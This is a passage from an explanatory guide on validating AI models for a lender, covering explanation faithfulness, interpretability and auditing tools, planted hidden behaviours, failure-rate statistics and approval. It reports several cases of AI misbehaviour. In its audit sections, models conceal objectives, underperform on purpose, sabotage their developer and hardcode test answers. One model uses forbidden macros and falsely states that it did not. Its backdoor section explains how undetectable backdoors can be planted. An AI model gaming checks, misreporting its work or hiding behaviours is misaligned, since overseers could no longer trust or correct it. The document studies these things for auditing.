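Planted hints are artificial, but similar omissions occur in ordinary decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 2,500 invented loan applications and changed one detail at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When the decision differed between the two versions, the model's reasoning mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one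 pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one. Gemma 3 27B favoured formally written applications by 4.4 points, also mostly without mentioning their tone.

A model's stated reasons are still informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had other models predict how each would answer for a similar patient. The predictors made 11% to 37% fewer errors when they saw the first model's explanation. For example, a predictor whose accuracy rises from 80% to 86% makes 30% fewer errors. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the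 same answer.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A validator can therefore put somewhat more trust in the written steps of a long calculation than in the reasons given for a yes-or-no judgment that the model could have made without writing anything.

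### Changing what the explanation names

A validator can treat any explanation as a prediction, however it was produced. If the explanation names an input as the reason, changing that input should change the output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to mistakes that language models make in ordinary use. When asked to explain some code, Gemma 3 27B said that a function would return numbers from 2 to 9, but it would return 2 to 11. The researchers suspected that the names of the function's two settings, "max" and "min", had misled the model. It made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, and in 1 of 30 after they renamed the settings "a" and "b". An investigation of this kind, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost $1 to $2.

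For the lender's model, the validator could take 100 flagged applicants whose explanations rank uneven income as the top factor. She first records her prediction that most of them should no longer be flagged if their income is steady. She then evens out their monthly income, keeping the yearly total the same, and scores them again. As a control, she changes an input that the explanations rank near the bottom, such as time at the current address. If the first change clears 80 applicants and the second clears 5, the explanations are a good guide to these decisions. If the changes clear 45 and 40, the explanations are not a good guide, because the low-ranked input affects the decisions almost as much as the top-ranked one.

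The validator should record the model's scores as well as its decisions. If an applicant's debts alone are enough to get her flagged, she will stay flagged after her income is evened out, even if her predicted risk falls from 60% to 20%, because the lender's cut-off may be below 20%. In such cases the validator can change income and debts together. The new values also have to be plausible for a real applicant. The result describes only how the model behaves, so it doesn't show that a plumber who arranges to be paid monthly becomes more likely to repay.

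A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the validator needs to run the original and the altered version repeatedly, as Karvonen and colleagues did. She should also change details that the explanation leaves out, such as religion or tone, since those were the ones Arcuschin and colleagues found to affect decisions. This takes many more cases, because a shift of 3.7 percentage points means about 92 extra approvals in 2,500 applications but only about four in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

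If the model's output doesn't change as an explanation implies it should, the lender shouldn't put that explanation in a refusal letter. An applicant told that her income is too irregular might spend a year evening it out and be refused again for the same undisclosed reason.

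## Looking inside a language model for hidden behaviour

Changing what an explanation names helps only when the validator has an output to explain, and some tendencies may never appear in her tests. Suppose the lender buys a chatbot to answer borrowers' questions, and the vendor has trained it to recommend a particular loan broker, but only to people who mention arrears with another lender. The validator could read thousands of ordinary answers without seeing this recommendation, and she may get a false denial if she asks the chatbot about it. Models can also develop such tendencies in training without anyone intending it.

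Interpretability tools might help, because they read or alter a model's internal activity. Between receiving words and producing them, a language model calculates long lists of numbers called activations, one list for each token (a word or part of a word) at each layer of the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens these activations to activity in the brain. The chatbot's activations might contain some trace of the broker even in conversations where it doesn't mention one.

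### Four tools

A probe is a small formula that detects one property. The validator could collect activations from 500 answers in which a model lies and 500 in which it tells the truth, and fit a logistic regression to them. The formula then gives a probability that the model is lying in a new conversation. She has to know what property she is looking for, and the probe can learn a shortcut like any other model. If the lies in her examples are longer than the true answers, it may detect length instead of lying.

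A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are fixed lists of numbers, called features, and the f's are their strengths. For any one token, nearly all the strengths are zero. The dictionary can have more entries than an activation has numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises the hypothesis behind the method, which is that models store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Another language model usually labels each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. For the chatbot, the labels might include "debt advice" or "company names".

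A validator can use a steering vector to change a model's activations instead of reading them. To make the vector, she runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. She then adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes a new answer. If the multiple is too large, the answer becomes incoherent.

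An activation oracle is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) run the suspect model on a prompt and save its activations. They then give the oracle a row of placeholders followed by a question, and add the saved activations at the placeholders' positions. The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive. The researchers tested it on models that hint at a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

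*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) improved how oracles are trained but found that they still often make false statements. Repeating the question helps to filter these out. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 47% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers that came up at least eight times, 94% were right, but only 19% of cases passed that filter. Extra training on narrow tasks never made the oracle better than a simple probe.

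| Tool | What the validator sees | What she needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A score for one property | Labelled examples of that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of labelled features for each token | A dictionary trained for that model |
| Steering vector | A normal and an altered answer, side by side | Contrasting texts, and a way to alter activations mid-answer |
| Activation oracle | Answers in plain words | An oracle trained on the same or a closely related model |

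An ordinary chat service doesn't expose activations, so a vendor that keeps its weights secret would have to run these tools itself on prompts the validator chooses.

### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

Nobody knows what hidden behaviours a real chatbot has, so nobody can count how many a tool missed. Researchers therefore train a known behaviour into a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the behaviour is. Bias tests can be checked in the same way, by adding artificial disparities and seeing whether the test detects them.

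In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The study listed 52 features that these graders supposedly rewarded, such as chocolate in recipes and the absence of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to produce 47 of these features and to conceal why it did so. Four teams with different levels of access looked for the model's objective, which was to get high scores from the graders, and three of them found it.

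One game with four teams can't show which kind of access matters most, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes replacing the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data helped most.

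The interpretability tools partly depended on the training data too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a sparse autoencoder had helped the agents when the researchers trained it on the same invented documents as the model, but not when they left those documents out. A validator without the vendor's training data would have to leave such documents out.

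Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version accurate. Agents with this tool sometimes found the objective without access to any training data. Agents that could search all the training text mostly looked in the later stages, where they expected the problem to be, so they did worse than agents that could search only the early text, which contained the invented documents.

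### AuditBench

A tool can do well in the auditing game just because it suits that one model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it, and one model in each pair is more resistant to admitting it.

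The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every condition, and in all but one it also had an extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each condition, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
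|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Getting the model to write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

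The best tool used only the model's outputs. The helper writes 20 or 100 pieces of unfinished text, and the model continues each one without the usual chat format, so that it no longer answers as an assistant. Even this may require the vendor's cooperation, since a chat service may not let a validator prompt the model without the chat format.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Activation oracles and a different steering vector did better, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

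The scoring behind these rates was lenient, because a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success. A real validator would have to follow up all ten. Every model tested also had a hidden behaviour to find, so the rates don't measure false alarms on models without one.

How often the tools found the hidden behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it in. Text completion with a helper found it in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. Asking a model for more text is a natural way to expose something it learned from documents. The method's overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the two groups trained on conversations must have been about 31%. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and more resistant to admitting the behaviour, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more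 than 2.1 points.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that did not change the result. One hidden behaviour was cheating at impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

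In other runs, the agent hardly used the tool it was given. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper, so the helper may have contributed mainly by doing a job the agent neglected. However, the agent relied too much on the summaries of other conversations. After reading them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of these runs, it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised.

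A clue can help a lot when the investigator follows it up. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 with two of the tools that use only outputs.

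A validator should therefore test a tool together with the people or agents who will use it. When they miss a planted behaviour, she can read the tool's output to see whether it contained a clue. If it did, better training or instructions for the users may help. Otherwise, she needs another tool.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often under all of them. The tools' success at detecting the quirks still varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer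 to how natural tendencies arise, than when they added them afterwards. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

Karvonen and colleagues, who traced a coding mistake to the names "max" and "min", also tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. A planted quirk often shows up as a concept that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little to what the agent has already read. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the cause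 and the behaviour, but stated the connection in only 0.6% of the cases where there was one.

This was a different task from searching for an unknown tendency. The agent could only read activations, not alter them. Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones, since the AuditBench models had learned not to admit theirs, whereas many natural quirks aren't concealed. The agent got no credit for any real oddity it found in Llama that the researchers hadn't planted.

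Another objection is that Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might get more out of the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues think a better investigator could reduce the need for helpers. But Karvonen and colleagues used the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8, then repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the tools still didn't help. A stronger investigator may also need the tools less. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model to guess facts about writers, such as their native language. It did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text, but Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than the small model did with either.

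The tools have improved since AuditBench. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe its own learned behaviours. They trained it on hundreds of models with planted behaviours, then tested it on AuditBench's 56 models. With it, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that works on activations. The lead may be smaller than six points, because AuditBench reported 58% for its best tool.

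The adapter did less well on a replica of the auditing-game model. Across 100 questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it, but never the objective behind them. Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on two models that deliberately underperform, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33% of these models' answers mentioned something like underperforming, compared with 16% of answers from similar models that don't underperform. A validator could therefore treat such an answer as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that a model is deliberately underperforming.

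### Internal evidence in a developer's own audits

Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to assess models before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

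The tool may not have been needed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four of the published cases, including this one, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a plain description of the behaviour.

Claims about what a model is privately representing are harder to check. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros (a kind of coding shortcut), but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. Although anyone could read the false line, only the descriptions of the model's activations referred to misleading a grader, and no training record can confirm those descriptions.

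Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. As a check, the researchers ran the tool on 50 real coding sessions, and it flagged two, both about designing tests. Rewriting the evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The researchers regard the figures as useful for comparing evaluations, but not as a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test.

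The descriptions also contain many false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that rebuilding the activation tests only whether a description includes enough information, so it doesn't penalise false additions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur across several tokens. They also find it impractical to describe the activation at every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens.

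Anthropic has tested its whole audit process by planting flaws in models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent examine three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This is encouraging, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and three is a very small sample. Even with no misses in three trials, the process could miss up to 63% of such saboteurs at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

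### When the search finds nothing

The validator can confirm a finding without relying on the tool that produced it. If an activation oracle's output includes a loan broker, she can write 100 conversations in which a customer mentions arrears with another lender, and 100 that are identical except for that detail. If the chatbot recommends the broker in 40 of the first set and 1 of the second, she has shown that mentioning the arrears makes the recommendation more likely.

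A search like this cannot confirm that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose a validator initially puts the chance of a hidden behaviour at 10%, and her method would find one 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.042/(0.042 + 0.9), or 4.5%. With the 22.2% success rate for the hardest AuditBench models, it falls only to 8%.

Repeating the same search may not help much, because it tends to miss the same behaviours each time, so trying a different kind of search is worth more. In AuditBench, the agent using plain chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely found another model's habit of praising Anthropic's researchers. None of the tools that work on activations helped find that habit. Getting the model to write the user's messages helped, because it wrote messages from people who said they worked at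 Anthropic.

The validator can estimate her own miss rate if the vendor allows her to train copies of the chatbot. A colleague could plant ten behaviours in ten copies, by training them on both conversations and documents, and mix them with some untouched copies. If her team finds six of the behaviours, her report to the lender can state, next to the result for the real chatbot, that the same search missed four of the ten planted behaviours and that natural ones may be harder to find.

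## Judging how much the tests prove and deciding on approval

A validator whose tests turn up no failures still has to work out how often the model could be failing. Suppose the lender's chatbot answers 1,000 customers' messages and never gives dangerous advice, such as telling someone in arrears to ignore a court letter. If it gives such advice with probability p each time, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound on p, already used to show how little a small test proves, is the value at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

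(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean answers are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and at that rate a million messages would produce 3,000 pieces of dangerous advice.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would have had at most a 5% chance of happening, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that chance, the validator would also need to know how likely the chatbot was to be bad before she tested it.

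If one of the 1,000 answers is dangerous, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and if two are dangerous, it becomes 6.3. A developer who fixes the fault and reruns the same messages cannot go back to using 3, because they have now used those messages to build the model.

### Why testing alone can't show that failures are very rare

The lender can tolerate errors in 15% of its loan decisions, so it can learn most of what it needs to know from a few hundred or a few thousand cases. When only very rare failures are tolerable, showing that they are that rare would take more tests than anyone can run, based on the rule of three.

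Driverless cars are the standard example of how much testing it can take to show that a system is safe. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

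A decade later, Waymo has nearly reached the lower figure, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. It says this is still too few to compare fatal crashes with statistical significance. The total also combines many releases of its software, so it is not a test of the current one. More common events are easier to measure. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That is strong evidence about serious crashes where Waymo drives, but analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that its cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

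Aircraft software has to meet a far stricter standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, from the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Running the tests faster than real time rarely helps, because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second and somebody has to check whether each output was right.

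Engineers had hoped to avoid the wait by removing bugs one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from a real program. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was good enough, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that testing and repair improve reliability more and more slowly because frequent faults show up early, leaving those that testers rarely meet. In one military-style command system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only with another long run without failures.

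Some reliability figures are still useful despite these arguments. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that the methods work for modest reliability targets.

### When the true bound is worse than 3/n

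The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and a random sample of real use. Both assumptions usually fail, and each failure tends to make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose the validator's 1,000 messages are 50 messages, each reworded 20 times. If the chatbot always handles all 20 versions of a message the same way, she has effectively run 50 tests, and the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%. In practice, the results for the versions will agree only partly. A common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each message and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, her 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 95 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 3%.

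Records from real use have the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can block a driverless car's next move. The monitor makes decisions in quick succession about nearly the same scene, so their independence is "only approximate, at best".

An unrepresentative sample can be even more misleading. If staff wrote the 1,000 test messages in good English but 10% of real customers write in another language, the test gives no information about those customers. If the chatbot failed every one of them, its overall failure rate would be over 10%. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Attackers are the extreme case, because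 they choose the messages most likely to cause a failure.

The records must also show what kind of failure occurred. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, the car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. If the log gave only the total, an assessor would have to guess the split, and Salako and Muhammad show that even assessors who try to guess cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Sorting the failures is also hard, because when the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct whether the car would otherwise have crashed. The lender has the same difficulty working out whether applicants it refused would have repaid.

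### Concentrating on dangerous cases

A validator can learn more from a limited number of tests by choosing cases where a failure is likely or would do the most harm. Suppose dangerous advice is possible only when a customer mentions a court letter, which happens in one message in 1,000. If the validator tests 3,000 such messages and sees no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.1% of those messages, or one in a million of all messages. She would have needed three million randomly chosen messages to establish the same bound.

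Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

This approach works only if somebody knows where the danger is. If the chatbot also gives dangerous advice about pensions, the one-in-a-million figure is wrong, and if court letters turn up in one message in 100, it is ten times too low. The Chandler crashes were all caused by people, so they can't reveal a kind of crash that only software would cause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that risk assessments for reactors and aircraft assume that engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. They consider this a poor fit for language models, which people use for almost anything.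 It is therefore better to add concentrated testing to a random sample of real messages than to replace the sample with it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A language model's answers vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, use this variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that no test has yet produced. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a bad answer, either by sending the request many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of one particular bad answer. They then examine how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of requests increases.

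In their formula, the logarithm of that worst probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the factor is one half:

| Requests | Chance of a bad answer to the worst request | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A validator who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

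Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts that went from 900 requests to 90,000. Their method gave underestimates, the more dangerous mistake, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

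A factor of ten is a wide margin for an approval decision, since it is the difference between one failure a month and one every three days. The forecast also depends on the ten worst requests in the sample, so a different sample could change it substantially. Jones and colleagues tested the method over at most a thousandfold increase, and they assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model. The method seems most useful for detecting danger, so a forecast of 1 in 10 is a good reason to delay a launch, but a reassuring forecast deserves less weight.

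### Combining the evidence in a safety argument

Since no single test is enough, developers of dangerous systems often write a safety argument, also called a safety case. It states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. Waymo uses such a document to decide whether to release new software, and uses its crash statistics as a check afterwards. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says the claim must be explicit, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

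The lender might argue that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 0.3% of answers, and that a second language model, which checks each answer before the customer sees it, misses 5% of the dangerous ones. On those figures, dangerous advice reaches customers in at most 0.015% of answers, or 150 in a million.

But language models share many of their errors, so the true figure could be as high as 0.3%. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to aircraft systems in which several separately written programs vote. They argued that no experiment could show that the programs failed independently at the very low rates required. A validator can at least test the filter on the chatbot's real mistakes instead of made-up examples.

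Some researchers start with a degree of confidence based on the system's design and update it mathematically after each test. Suppose engineers are 50% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, and think that otherwise it fails once in 1,000. After 3,000 uses without a failure, they can be 95% sure that it meets the 1-in-100,000 rate. From the tests alone, they would have needed 300,000 failure-free uses to be that confident. But if a bad system would fail once in 50,000 uses, the same 3,000 uses raise their confidence only to 51%. When there are few failures or none, the result depends heavily on the engineers' initial assumptions.

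One response is conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the most pessimistic assumptions that fit what the assessor can defend. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that this can still support useful claims, and that prior knowledge helps a lot if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road tests begin. Littlewood and Strigini were less hopeful about the most demanding systems. They thought combining different kinds of evidence would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not high enough for those systems.

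### Backdoors that inspection can't find

A theorem from 2022 limits what a validator can promise, even if she can inspect the model's weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir considered a dishonest developer who wants to control a model after selling it. The developer plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering the input very slightly. An applicant who had bought the key from the lender's vendor might change her stated income by a few pence and get her loan.

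They proved two results. One applies to any model but assumes that the validator can only submit inputs and read outputs. The developer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, the technique that banks and websites use to prove that a message is genuine. The backdoor activates only if the input's small details form a valid signature. Finding even one input on which the tampered model's output differs from the clean one's would be as hard as forging a signature, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time.

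The other result holds even if the validator has every weight and all the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks, which get some of their weights from random numbers. The developer trains on the real data normally but chooses the "random" numbers so that they hide a key. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the validator would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

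The theorem does not show that any model on sale has a backdoor, and the paper does not prove the theorem's stronger half for the large language models that companies now use. Because the theorem concerns deliberate concealment, it is no reason to stop looking for ordinary faults. But unless the cryptographic assumptions are false, no computationally feasible inspection can certify every model as free of backdoors. The validator can report which methods she used and what they would have missed, as in a search with planted behaviours. A deployer that needs more assurance has to control how the model is made, for example by having people it trusts repeat the training with random numbers that the vendor didn't choose.

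### Taking the decision

The deployer can now approve the model, approve it with limits, require changes or refuse it. It should compare the tolerance in the written claim with the upper bound on the error rate, rather than with the error rate measured in the test.

If the bound is within the tolerance for every group and use in the claim, the deployer can approve the model. If it is within the tolerance for only some of them, the deployer can restrict the model to those. If a fault has a known cause, such as the uneven-income rule, the deployer should fix it and test again on new cases. The deployer should refuse approval if the model clearly exceeds the tolerance and nobody knows how to fix it. The deployer should also refuse if a single failure would be intolerable and there is neither enough evidence that failures are rare nor a safeguard that would catch one.

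For the lender, suppose the developer has removed the uneven-income rule and the validator has tested the new version. Her finding might read:

> **The model is approved with limits until 31 December 2027.** The claim tested was that the model, when used to decide which online applicants for small personal loans to refuse, will get no more than 15% of cases wrong among either salaried or self-employed applicants. The test used 2,000 loans from 2024 that the developer had never seen. The lender had made these loans to every applicant, whatever the score. The model got 247 of 1,900 salaried borrowers wrong (13%) and 12 of 100 self-employed borrowers (12%). At 95% confidence, the true error rates could be as high as 14% and 19%. The evidence supports the claim for salaried applicants, but the self-employed sample was too small. The test did not cover applicants who come through brokers, loans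 above £10,000, a recession, or applicants who know how the model works and adjust their answers. In a check of 100 files marked as defaults, three borrowers had only changed banks, so all the error rates are approximate. The model may refuse salaried applicants, but a loan officer must decide on every self-employed applicant it flags. This approval ends early if anyone changes the model or the lender starts to take applications from brokers.

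The model's error rate in this test was slightly lower for self-employed borrowers than for salaried ones, yet only the self-employed need a loan officer. This limit reflects how little the lender knows about them, although it may look unfair. If the model's error rate for the self-employed really is 12%, results for a little over 400 of them would bring the upper bound down to 15%, and the lender could then lift the limit. In the meantime, the lender should measure the loan officers' error rate, because it may be higher than the model's.

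### Using a model before validation is finished

The Federal Reserve accepts that an urgent business need may lead a bank to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, it advises the bank to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

The lender could let the unfinished model approve loans but not refuse them, cap it at 200 loans a month of no more than £5,000 each, and end the permission after 90 days. These limits would put at most £3 million at stake. The expiry date matters most, because without one nobody has a reason to finish the validation. JPMorgan used one model for years without the approval its own rules required.

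### Pressure to approve

By the time the validator reports, the deployer may have announced a launch date and the developer may be waiting for a bonus. If her bound for self-employed applicants is 19% and the tolerance is 15%, a manager can suggest raising the tolerance to 20% without asking her to lie.

The manager may have a good case for loosening the tolerance, since it is a business decision and the first figure may have been too strict. But the finding should keep the original tolerance, and the manager should record the new one separately, with a reason, a name and a date, so that everybody can see who accepted the risk if the model later fails. A manager who overrules a refusal should record the same details. Banks can also reduce the pressure on validators by giving the people whose models they review no say in their pay or promotion.

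### Spotting a report that claims too much

A reader who can't repeat the tests can still check whether the wording goes beyond them:

| Wording | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "The model is safe." | For which use, for whose cases, and at what rate of failure? |
| "We found no failures." | In how many tests? After 300 clean ones, the rate could still be 1%. |
| "We ran a million tests." | How many were independent, and how many came from real use? |
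| "The error rate is 12%." | What is the upper bound, and how many versions did the developer try? |
| "It scored 95% on a public benchmark." | Could the model have seen the questions in training? |
| "We inspected the weights and found no hidden behaviour." | How many planted behaviours did the same search miss? |

Missing sections are as informative as bad wording. The Federal Reserve says that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, so a report that lists no untested conditions is probably incomplete. Someone who sees many reports from the same validator can also check whether the results cluster just inside the tolerances, as the dishonest auditors' readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. If one model after another comes in at 14.8% against a limit of 15%, the reader should ask to see the raw results.

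## Monitoring the model after approval

The lender's approval runs out at the end of 2027 because the evidence behind it ages. The validator tested the model on loans from 2024, but the lender uses it on people who apply later. Four kinds of change can make the test results misleading:

| What changes | Example at the lender | Where it shows first |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | An advertising campaign brings in younger applicants | The mix of applicants |
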